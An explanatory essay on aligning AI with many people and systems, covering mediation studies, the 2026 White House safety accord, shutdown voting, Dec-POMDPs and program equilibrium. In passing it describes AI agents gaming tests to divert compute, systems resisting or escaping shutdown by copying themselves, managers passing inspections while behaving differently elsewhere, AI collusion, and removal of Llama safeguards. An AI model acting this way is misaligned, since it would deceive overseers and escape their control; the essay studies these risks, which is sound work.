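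The AI mediator served two principals, so this was multi/single delegation. Yang and Nyarko achieved this with a general-purpose model and suitable instructions, which is evidence that methods developed for single users can also work for several. But the participants weren't competing with each other for bonuses, and the deal affected nobody else. They also didn't have to keep a promise they would have gained by breaking. In the game with human review, a mediator could easily get both boards to agree to keep review, but each would still gain by secretly dropping it later.

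Disputes between angry people are a harder test. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked people to play an online seller in a quarrel with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes had no mediator, some were mediated by GPT-5 models, and some by another participant with no special training. The AI mediators were better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs. Hale and Gratch found only marginal statistical evidence that the AI mediators helped more when a trade-off could benefit both sides.

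Before the dispute began, each side said what it wanted most, and Hale and Gratch's human and AI mediators could see those answers. In a real dispute, people might exaggerate how much they care about something to get more of it, just as one of two colleagues can mislead a robot that serves them both.

AI can also help people prepare for mediation. In two studies for *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), people who prepared with an AI system reported short-term results broadly comparable to those of people who prepared with professional mediators. This finding is encouraging for access to mediation, but it covers how people felt about their preparation, not what they later agreed to.

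People may be reluctant to let AI negotiate for them. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment with more than 200 people, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results when the AI negotiated in their place. If rivals delegate and win, people may feel forced to do the same. Newer models would probably do better in all these experiments. But the experiments were about individual sales and quarrels, and none tested whether AI can help a large group of competitors limit a dangerous technology.

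### Developers' attempts to coordinate in 2026

AI developers have tried to coordinate mostly through ordinary politics. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

On 29 September, the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of safeguards. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding".

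In early December, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies had until 31 December to hire their auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

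The accord supports the optimistic view because it shows that fierce competitors can agree quickly after a clear warning. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. But hiring an auditor costs a company far less than delaying a product, so the accord is weak evidence that rivals would keep an agreement that hurt their business. The four layers also check each company's models separately, so they could miss harm that competitors' systems cause together.

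In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

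The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days on its own, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between the two waiting periods fits a social dilemma, in which a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too. Competition law can also discourage companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down, as Critch mentioned in 2021, and legislation would avoid that problem.

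Anthropic's decision to accept any delay on its own doesn't fit the simple game between two boards. Amodei explains it with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company gets some private benefit from caution, and the dilemma is milder than it looks. But the evidence is mainly his own account, and his company benefits from a reputation for safety. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

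No Chinese company signed the accord, although Chinese developers are only months behind. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the two countries were moving further apart.

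All this tests today's institutions but only partly tests Shulman's prediction, which was about leaders with loyal and very capable AI advisers. Leaders in 2026 had plenty of warnings from people. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports, but Scientific American quotes academics who see hype in the company's warnings about AI that improves itself. Honest AI advisers could help settle such disagreements about facts if all sides trusted them. A government may not trust the advice of a model whose maker stands to gain from the resulting policy, and a rival government has even less reason to. So besides being loyal to its user, such an adviser must be honest in a way that other people can check.

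## Does progress on single/single alignment lower the risk or bring deployment forward?

Better methods for aligning one AI system with one user can help researchers who study larger groups, but they can also help companies release powerful systems sooner. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish research benefits from deployment benefits. A company may use single/single research to sell a product to many customers before anyone has studied how the copies will interact, and the early release can do harm.

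Suppose a laboratory discovers how to make a scheduling program follow its user's wishes almost perfectly. The discovery helps a university team study how two such programs bargain over an appointment. But if, a month later, a company sells the program to a million people, the programs will start competing for appointments before the team has finished. The company's engineers don't know what will happen when the programs compete, because they tested the program with one user at a time.

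Critch described a longer chain of effects to the Future of Life Institute. Transparency research helps an institution understand each of its AI systems, so it can direct many more of them, and its rivals do the same. No institution then understands the combined effect of all the systems on the world, even though each understands its own.

People can usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but not if the mistake causes extinction. Critch and Krueger conclude that society may need to understand multi/multi delegation very soon after someone solves single/single delegation for a powerful system.

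### Four side effects

Critch and Krueger warn that any solution to single/single delegation could have four side effects: racing, enfeeblement, misleading safety precedents and premature proliferation.

Progress on single/single alignment could make racing worse, because institutions developing nearly prepotent AI would be more willing to release it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, so making AI safer could start a race. For example, a developer that would gain 10 points from releasing a system and lose 100 in a disaster would hold back if the chance of disaster were 20%, because its expected loss would be 20 points. If better alignment cut the chance to 5%, the expected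 loss would fall to 5 points and the developer would release the system. The actual risk would then rise from zero to 5%, even though the system was safer. But if the developer would have released the system anyway, better alignment would cut the risk from 20% to 5%.

Enfeeblement means that people lose abilities because AI does so much for them. Critch imagines people who have become so bad at arithmetic that they misjudge the risks of AI and fail to shut it down. Better alignment could speed up enfeeblement, since people will hand more work to an assistant that rarely makes mistakes. Critch and Krueger suggest monitoring abilities such as numeracy, literacy and attention span, so that people would notice a widespread decline.

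Misleading safety precedents are methods that work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones. For example, switching off a faulty machine is usually a good plan, but it may be politically impossible if the machine runs a country's food distribution, and it may not work if the machine makes plans to prevent it. Even a safety feature that works can encourage carelessness. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of seat belts, which can lead drivers to take more risks.

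The million scheduling programs were a case of premature proliferation. Critch and Krueger fear that interactions between many users and systems could destabilise society, but they don't predict how.

### When do developers release a system?

In 2020, Critch wrote that progress on robustness to changing conditions would mostly help companies release products sooner. Paul Christiano replied that Critch seemed to assume companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed.

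To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a product starts with 80 points for reliability and 50 for speed, and each score rises by 1 point a month. Researchers then discover a method that immediately adds 10 points to reliability.

| Developer releases when | Without the new method | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 95 | Month 15: reliability 95, speed 65 | Month 5: reliability 95, speed 55 |
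| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | Month 10: reliability 90, speed 60 | Month 5: reliability 95, speed 55 |

If the standard is fixed at 95, the method brings release forward by ten months and the product is equally reliable. If the developer adds the scores together, customers get a safer product, with 95 + 55 instead of 90 + 60. Release still comes five months earlier, so Christiano's model doesn't remove Critch's worry about time.

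Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming a fixed standard. He thought reliability mattered so much in real release decisions that one could roughly treat it as the only factor. Many cases also fall between the two models. For example, if the developer counted each point of reliability as nine points of speed, the method would bring release forward by nine months and make the product only one point more reliable.

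Whether an earlier but safer release is better depends on the product. If the scores are percentages of tasks done correctly, going from 90 to 95 halves the failure rate. That is a clear gain for a scheduling program, unless people respond by using it more than twice as much. For a nearly prepotent system, the lost months might matter more. Critch feared that faster progress in alignment would leave society less time to agree on international treaties about AI.

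### Evidence about release decisions

Companies' release records could help settle the disagreement. If Critch is right, breakthroughs in robustness methods should lead to earlier releases, and products should fail about as often at release as they did before the methods improved. If Christiano is right, products released after a breakthrough should fail less often, and companies should sometimes accept a slower product in exchange for fewer failures. Researchers would have to compare failures on the same tasks, because a company with a more reliable model may start selling it for harder work.

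Some recent evidence bears on this indirectly. In the market that Bansal and colleagues simulated, GPT-4o was much easier to manipulate than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies had released both models, which counts against the whole industry having a single standard of reliability for release. But the models came from different companies and Claude was newer, so each company could still have had its own fixed standard.

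Mythos Preview seemed too dangerous for general release in 2026 because people could misuse its hacking skills. Neither model explains this concern, since making those skills more reliable would have increased the danger.

A developer's standard may also depend on its rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A company might similarly insist on a reliability of 95 while leading and accept 85 once a rival overtakes it. The participants weren't running companies, though, so this is only weak evidence about real releases.

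In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" between badly aligned and trustworthy AI. Companies have little reason to release a system that hardly does what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it is safe enough to trust. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. He says he wouldn't release it, but expects that others would. If the risks were independent, about 700,000 such releases would bring the chance of extinction to about 50%.

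If Krueger is right, the value of further progress depends on whether a system is reliable enough to sell. Companies already sell today's AI models widely, so better alignment of these models mostly means fewer failures. For a future system that is still too unreliable to sell, the same progress could lead a company to release it too early.

### Christiano's direct case for alignment

Christiano also made a simpler argument for alignment research. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more competent than people. This is less likely to happen if developers can better control what their systems try to do. He asked which part of this argument Critch rejected, and whether, for example, Critch thought that developers would get this control anyway or that they wouldn't release AI without it.

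Nisan, another participant in the discussion, doubted that companies would wait. He expected them to release AI with "slipshod alignment", and didn't think a product was aligned well enough to be safe just because it passed an internal review and avoided immediate lawsuits. This weakens the comparison with robustness. Customers soon notice if a self-driving car can't drive safely in rain, so the fault may delay its release. A system with the wrong goal could pass every test and be released on schedule. Research that corrected the goal would make the product safer without bringing its release forward.

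Alignment research may also help governments regulate AI. Rohin Shah gave the example of a rule that chatbots should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. To comply, a company would need to be able to train a chatbot to follow the rule and make sure it still did so in unfamiliar situations. Both are single/single problems. Nisan added that once better techniques exist, governments can more easily demand that companies use them.

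These are good reasons to value alignment research even if it speeds up some releases, but they don't show that the next researcher to enter the field should work on it.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Critch expected customer demand to lead companies to fund most alignment research. In the interview, he predicted that companies would also pay for robustness, and for transparency within ten years.

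Critch expected the most dangerous problems to stay neglected because they are difficult, unprofitable and nobody's job. He compared them to a medical visit that ends in a large bill because nobody got the insurer's approval in advance. The patient, the doctor or an administrator could have checked. None of them wanted the bill, and no one in particular is to blame for it. He thought the same could happen when several companies' AI systems cause harm together.

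Critch therefore thought that an extra researcher would do more good by studying how AI systems and their owners can bargain, cooperate and govern one another. If 1,000 people work on alignment and 20 on bargaining, one more person adds 0.1% to the alignment workforce or 5% to the bargaining workforce. Assuming equal percentage increases are equally productive, alignment would have to be more than 50 times as important for the newcomer to do more good there. Critch applied this reasoning only to newcomers. In 2021 he said he didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch unless the other subject naturally interested them.

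Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment, so each could make a big difference. Companies might invest heavily later, but a field is hard to expand quickly, and fast progress in AI could leave little time. This argument is weaker in 2026, now that hundreds of people work on alignment at AI companies, although it may still apply to problems those companies ignore.

He also argues that commercial pressure might produce AI that satisfies customers and boards but isn't safe, because many of them will be content with a misaligned system as long as it appears to be doing a good job. This argument doesn't depend on how many people work in the field.

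*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect too little spending on safety. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. Diversion reduces the amount of useful work the AI does, so firms want fewer human workers to complement it, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because profit is part of the agents' objective, they then have a reason to divert less.

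But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and each firm ignores its small contribution to that risk. Firms can pay to check on their agents, but if they all check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Human welfare can improve if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to checking. Diversion was fairly low under the central estimates, which Pinter obtained by asking AI models. Those estimates are a weak guide to the real economy, and more pessimistic ones implied much larger losses.

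In Pinter's model, companies have some reason to pay for alignment, as Critch says, but they may pay too little, as Christiano fears. Since firms must act together to improve on this, getting enough single/single safety work may itself depend on cooperation between competitors.

Vanessa Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that aligning AI with society should be the main focus. She thought the choice between that problem and single/single alignment depended partly on how hard each was. If researchers were going to solve single/single alignment in time anyway, newcomers should work on the social problem. If single/single alignment was very hard and solving it would make the social problem easy, they should work on single/single alignment. She thought the choice also depended on how badly most people would fare if a small elite controlled aligned AI.

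### Safety research and its users

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) extended his argument to all technical safety research. He argued that no advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. An obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one, and a truthful AI can explain how. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, so they can build it faster.

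In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) similarly argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants to seize power with AI needs a system that reliably follows orders. But they also consider misaligned AI a catastrophic risk, and they think alignment doesn't in principle have to make misuse easier.

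Critch didn't think faster progress was always worse. He was glad OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with AI. He also mentioned the argument that if powerful AI arrives later, it may advance more abruptly because much more computing power will be available. Krueger expects a far bigger jump when companies stop waiting for people to make decisions, since staff may take weeks to discuss results that an AI system could act on in milliseconds.

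Several readers thought Critch was attacking a view that few researchers hold. One wrote that most researchers believe their work will probably help, not that it is bound to. Another argued that work on obedience could be worth doing even if it brought powerful AI closer, provided that AI nobody can control is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people. This seems right. Critch's examples show that alignment research can do harm, but not that it does more harm than good.

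Another reader suggested that some technical work is overwhelmingly positive, including tests for dangerous capabilities and BadLlama, a demonstration that people could remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama models. Someone replied that whether such work was positive depended on its being published, since a shady company could keep the same technique to itself and use it to get around the safeguards.

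*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. For example, researchers can check whether a new method improves an image classifier's anomaly detection more than its general accuracy would predict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model by Carlsmith that makes the same idea more precise. In this model, a developer is safe as long as the capability level it can handle safely is higher than the level it has reached. If these levels are 60 and 50, its margin is 10 points. A new alignment method that raises the safe level to 70 doubles the margin, but if the developer also uses the method to build AI faster and reaches 65, the margin shrinks to 5.

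Such numbers are difficult to predict before doing the research, and Critch didn't want the uncertainty to paralyse anyone. In the 2020 interview, he said he had met researchers who avoided promising topics for fear of accidentally helping to destroy the world. He turned down some topics himself, but mainly because others were already working on them.

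## What would research on many humans and many systems study?

Most of Critch and Krueger's research directions fall outside the single/single case. Some extend familiar alignment work, but others start from problems that can't occur with one person and one system, such as users outvoting one another or one program having to infer what another has observed.

### One system for several people

A company that trains a model on many people's ratings has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it. Suppose three people rank three answers A-B-C and two people rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But if every person compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons, A wins six and C wins two. The standard reward model then gives B the highest score because it has the most wins. Specialists in social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision,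 call this rule the Borda count.

B wins only because C is included, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, A would beat B. A company could therefore change which answer its model ranks higher by changing which weak alternatives the raters see. B may still be the better choice, because two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Engineers can use social choice theory to see how the rules differ, but it doesn't establish which rule is right.

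Critch expects this work to matter because the public will eventually demand that AI systems treat groups of people acceptably. If the necessary methods are ten years of research away, a company can plausibly claim that the demand is impossible to meet. That claim is harder to defend once somebody has published a working method.

A fair rule also depends on people answering honestly. In the earlier example of two colleagues who share a robot, the first could gain 4 points by exaggerating her love of paperclips, but the second would lose 9.5. Critch and Krueger suggest borrowing from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which honest bidders never regret their bids. Each person pays an amount equal to what the others lose because of her wishes.

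If both colleagues are honest, the robot makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The second colleague would have chosen this anyway, so the first pays nothing and keeps her 50 points. If the first colleague exaggerates and gets 90 paperclips, she receives 54 points but pays 9.5, leaving her with 44.5. The second colleague pays 4 points when both are honest, because without her the robot would have made 90 paperclips and the first colleague would have had 54 points instead of 50. That leaves the second colleague with 46, still more than the 40.5 she would get from 90 paperclips.

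This works if the colleagues can pay in something they value equally. If they pay in money, a rich colleague can buy the result she wants more easily than a poor one. They also can't simply divide the payments among themselves afterwards, since each would then have a new reason to misreport.

People who share a system may disagree about facts as well as about what they want. Suppose Ada and Ben own a farm and have to agree how a program should divide this year's profit. Ada is 90% sure the summer will be wet, and Ben is 90% sure it will be dry. They could split the profit equally, or they could agree that Ada gets 90% after a wet summer and Ben gets 90% after a dry one. Under the second plan, each expects to receive 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the profit, so both prefer it to an equal split.

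Critch and Stuart Russell's 2017 paper on a system with several masters shows that this pattern is general. If no alternative to a plan looks better to everyone beforehand, the plan gives more weight over time to the people whose beliefs best predict what the system observes. These people are in effect betting against each other. After a wet summer, Ben has lost the bet and has a strong reason to want the program switched off before it acts on the result.

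### Ranking the principals

The published rules for today's chatbots mostly settle conflicts by rank. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has roughly the same order, but the order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that a business can't remove.

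For example, an airline might tell its assistant not to discuss other airlines' fares. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, the assistant should follow that instruction. But under Anthropic's rules it should also tell her it can't help with this, so she can look elsewhere.

Ranking is simple and predictable, which matters in a product that handles millions of conversations. But it doesn't help when the people in conflict have the same rank, as in a family that shares an assistant, and it gives the most authority to the company that wrote the ranking. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a powerful customer had to accept that authority.

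### Who may switch it off?

A group that shares a system has to decide how many members must agree to shut it down. Suppose five people oversee a system. If it becomes dangerous, each has an 80% chance of noticing and voting to stop it. If it is working well, each has a 5% chance of voting to stop it by mistake.

| Votes needed to shut down | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a good one |
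|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 23% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | 0.00003% |

If the system could kill everyone, it makes sense to let any one overseer stop it, despite the false alarms. If it runs a city's electricity, a 23% chance of a needless blackout at each vote is unacceptable. No setting in this table works well for a system that is both dangerous and essential, which is a reason not to build dangerous systems that people can't safely interrupt.

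The calculation assumes that the overseers decide independently. If all five read the same misleading report, they will probably make the same mistake, so five overseers are hardly better than one. An overseer could also abuse the power by threatening a shutdown to get something else.

Critch and Krueger also describe a problem that a single overseer wouldn't have. A committee member who suspects the system may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the others might vote against it and the system might then learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. The committee therefore needs somewhere to talk that the system can't observe. As a backup, engineers could train the system not to act on the committee's private discussions if it comes across them, but then a leak might go unnoticed.

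### One person and a team of systems

A team of AI systems that serves one person has no conflict of interest to resolve, but it can still fail because its members know different things. Researchers usually describe this problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by seven items, ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩. In the haulage firm with separate programs for rotas and deliveries, they would be:

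- I, the set of agents, here the two programs.
- S, the possible states of the world, such as which drivers are at work and which orders are waiting.
- A, the joint actions, each of which contains one action for every agent.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a changes state s into state s′.
- R(s, a), a single reward that all the agents share.
- Ω, the joint observations, each of which contains one observation for every agent.
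- O(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents receive joint observation o after action a leads to state s′.

The agents try to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + βR(s₁, a₁) + β²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where β is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each agent has to choose its actions using only what it has observed itself. The rota program may know that half the drivers are off on Friday while the delivery program knows only that Friday's orders are urgent.

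A single agent can summarise all its observations as a belief, a probability for each possible state, and act on that. A member of a team needs more than a belief about the state, because its best action also depends on what the others have observed and how they will act.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that adding a second agent makes the problem far harder. The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other's, and the team loses a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same correctly tiled floor. The agents can be certain of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a tile for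 every position. If the floor is about a million tiles wide, the environment needs 80 steps to pick the positions, but the agents need a plan for about a trillion tiles.

So no method can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Even in tiny problems, the number of possible plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, one agent has 128 possible plans for three steps and about nine quintillion for six.

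Real teams rarely face such a hard problem, since their members can talk. If all the agents could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, they would face the same problem as a single agent. But messages take time, and an agent that reads everything the others have seen has less time for its own work. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues therefore also consider agents that receive a common random signal, which lets them coordinate their choices without exchanging messages. Their method can get as close to the best plan as desired, although in practice it can run out of time or memory first.

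The person in charge has difficulty understanding what the team is doing. Critch and Krueger propose hierarchies in which AI managers write reports that people can read. If every manager oversees ten others, three levels are enough for a thousand systems, and the person at the top reads only ten reports. But warnings can get lost on the way up. If each level passes on 90% of warnings, only 73% of those that must pass through three levels reach the top.

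### Switching off a whole team

A shutdown procedure that is safe for one system may be dangerous when every system uses it at once. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, which can manage if one doctor stays home sick but not if all of them do.

Suppose a firm has 200 driverless vans. When a van shuts down, it parks at the roadside and one of four human dispatchers spends five minutes arranging its recovery. This works well for a single van. If the firm shuts down all 200 at once, each dispatcher has 50 vans to recover, and the last ones block the road for more than four hours. Testing the vans one at a time would not reveal this delay.

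A partial shutdown can be worse than a complete one or none. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers have stopped work. If the firm switches off the program that keeps its vans apart and a few vans don't receive the order to stop, those vans are more dangerous than before. The firm would need to stop the vans first and the traffic program last, and check that each stage had worked before starting the next.

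A system might also copy its code to another machine before it shuts down, so it isn't clear when a team counts as switched off. Critch and Krueger identified problems in controlling teams but left research directions to later researchers. Network engineers have methods for shutting down faulty components, but these mostly rely on components that follow fixed rules instead of learned ones.

### Four directions for many people and many systems

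Critch and Krueger describe four directions for the multi/multi case, and they offer them as a beginning.

One research direction is to work out which resources a group would need to build prepotent AI, so that governments know when to require outside inspection. Farms in the United States already face certain rules once they reach a given size or store a given amount of fuel. Critch and Krueger want similar lines between computing work that is obviously safe, work that needs precautions, work that needs outside supervision, and work that nobody should do. They warn that developers may stay just below a published threshold, as drivers stay close to the speed limit, so regulators should set it low. A threshold applied to each group separately would also miss groups whose systems become dangerous only in combination.

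Researchers could also try to teach AI systems the unwritten rules of a society. Critch and Krueger imagine Alice, who offers to have her company buy goods from Bob's company at an absurdly high price because they are dating. Bob's shareholders would profit, but he refuses because he feels that Alice would be betraying her employer. A system aligned only with Bob's company might accept. Researchers could study this problem with self-driving cars, since each car has to protect its own passenger while respecting other cars and not causing traffic jams.

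Critch and Krueger also want to prevent people from modifying AI systems in ways that make them dangerous to others. They suggest disguising a program's code and monitoring access to the hardware needed to alter it. Preventing modification has become harder since 2020, because developers now publish the weights of capable models and anyone can retrain them. These protections could also stop people from repairing a faulty system.

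The remaining direction concerns economic and social roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. In Critch and Krueger's example, a business owner writes a blog to attract customers. She pays a search-ranking firm to improve the layout, then write the headlines, and finally write everything. Each step makes sense because her competitors have done the same, but she ends up with no role in her own blog. To study when this happens, Critch and Krueger turn to a branch of game theory in which players choose programs instead of actions.

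### Programs that read each other

In the game between two boards, dropping human review is better for each board whatever the other does. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, showed in 2004 that this can change if each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how his solution works. Suppose each board submits this program:

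*If the other program is identical to this one, keep review. Otherwise, drop it.*

The programs are identical, so both keep review and each board gets 3 points. If A's board submits a different program, B's program drops review. A's board then gets 2 points if its new program drops review and 1 if it keeps it. Both are worse than 3, and the same is true for B's board, so neither has a reason to change its program. This is a program equilibrium, in which no player can gain by replacing their program while the others keep theirs. The boards don't have to trust each other or play more than once.

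Two programs that always drop review are also an equilibrium, because if B's program always drops review, A's board can't do better than to drop it too. Reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The identical-program rule is also very fragile. If B's engineers add one blank line to their program, both programs drop review. A more robust program would look at what its rival does instead of how its code is written. Critch and others have studied a cautious program that keeps review only if it can prove that its rival will keep review too. When it meets a copy of itself, this looks circular, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. But a result in mathematical logic, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, settles the matter:

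1. Let p be the statement that the cautious program keeps review when it meets its copy.
2. The program keeps review if it finds a proof of p. One can therefore prove the sentence "if p has a proof, then p is true".
3. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove this sentence about p, one can prove p itself.
4. So there is a proof of p. Both programs find it, and both keep review.

A real program can't search forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which led to a journal article in 2019, Critch extended the argument to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. These programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

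The cautious program is never exploited, because it keeps review only after proving that its rival will too, and everything it can prove is true. Duclaux and colleagues tested it against a trusting program, which keeps review unless it can prove that its rival will drop it. Nobody had been able to work out what the two would do. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "keep" and "drop" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must do opposite things. Since the cautious program can't be exploited, it drops review and the trusting one keeps it. In the boards' game, the cautious program's owner gets 4 points and the trusting program's owner gets 1. A computer has checked the proof.

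### From proofs to real systems

Programmers have found these ideas difficult to use. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). The next tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated social dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string, so it wasn't just relying on the names.

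They also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs for two such games and revise them after reading their opponents' previous versions. They told some copies to deceive where that would help. Those copies wrote programs that included feints and attempts at exploitation, but the programs did not score much better than their opponents.

These results come from older models, and newer ones would probably read code more accurately. But predicting what a program will do is weaker than proving it, and a board that relied on a wrong prediction could lose what it hoped to gain. The programs were also short, readable code, while a modern AI manager is mostly a huge collection of numbers, and sharing those numbers with a rival would give away the product. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other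 agents' strategies. This would make the idea more practical but wouldn't provide a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that learn only part of the truth about each other. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, inspection leaves the possible outcomes the same as in the original game. Suppose B's board lets A's board test its manager on a hundred sample products. B can submit a manager that keeps review for those hundred products and drops it for all others. The tests are useful only if the manager can't tell them from real work. Any agreement between companies or countries to inspect each other's AI would have the same weakness.

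People are at a disadvantage in such an arrangement because they can't publish the contents of their minds. AI systems that can prove their reliability to each other may prefer to deal with other AI systems. Critch and Krueger therefore define a human-compatible equilibrium using a program that accurately predicts how a particular person behaves towards a particular AI system. If that program and the AI system are in a program equilibrium, there is some assurance that neither side will gain by replacing the person. A rule that rewards only humans, such as a law requiring a human judge, is one trivial way to achieve this. Critch and Krueger ask whether people would be irreplaceable in any other kind of game, but have no answer.

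### Research agendas since 2020

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Critch singled out as an exception to the field's neglect of groups, organises the subject by what agents need in order to cooperate. They need to understand each other, communicate, make commitments that others can believe, and have institutions such as shared rules. Program equilibrium is mainly a method of commitment. The paper covers cooperation among people, among machines, and between the two, so it is broader than Critch and Krueger's concern with extinction.

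Newer agendas pay more attention to what large groups of agents could do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that most safety methods assume a single powerful system, but that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first asks the second to find company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to analyse them.

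No developer would have built or tested such a system as a whole. The researchers suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, and for groups of agents that form stable, high-bandwidth connections. Under Critch and Krueger's test of operational separation, such a group would be turning into one system. A regulator who counted the agents only once could miss the change.

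*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection: the design of the markets where agents trade, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. It builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which distinguishes economies of AI agents by whether people designed them and by how freely they connect to the human economy. In the safest version, agents reach outside data only through approved channels, and a person checks their output before it affects the real world.

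That check would be expensive. If agents made a million transactions a day and one person could check 200, the economy would need 5,000 checkers. Companies could trade faster and more cheaply outside that economy, so they would face the same temptation as the two boards. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) raises a related concern that safety certificates could penalise participants who follow the rules.

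Work from 2025 and 2026 includes more developed proposals than Critch and Krueger had, and has some funding from organizations such as Schmidt Sciences. The firmest results are still mathematical and concern small games. Nobody has shown that a designed market would keep a large population of capable agents safe.

### Could better cooperation make matters worse?

Research that helps AI systems cooperate could also help them collude against people. This is the main objection to the field, and its founders raised it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some of the abilities that cooperation requires are close to those needed for coercion.

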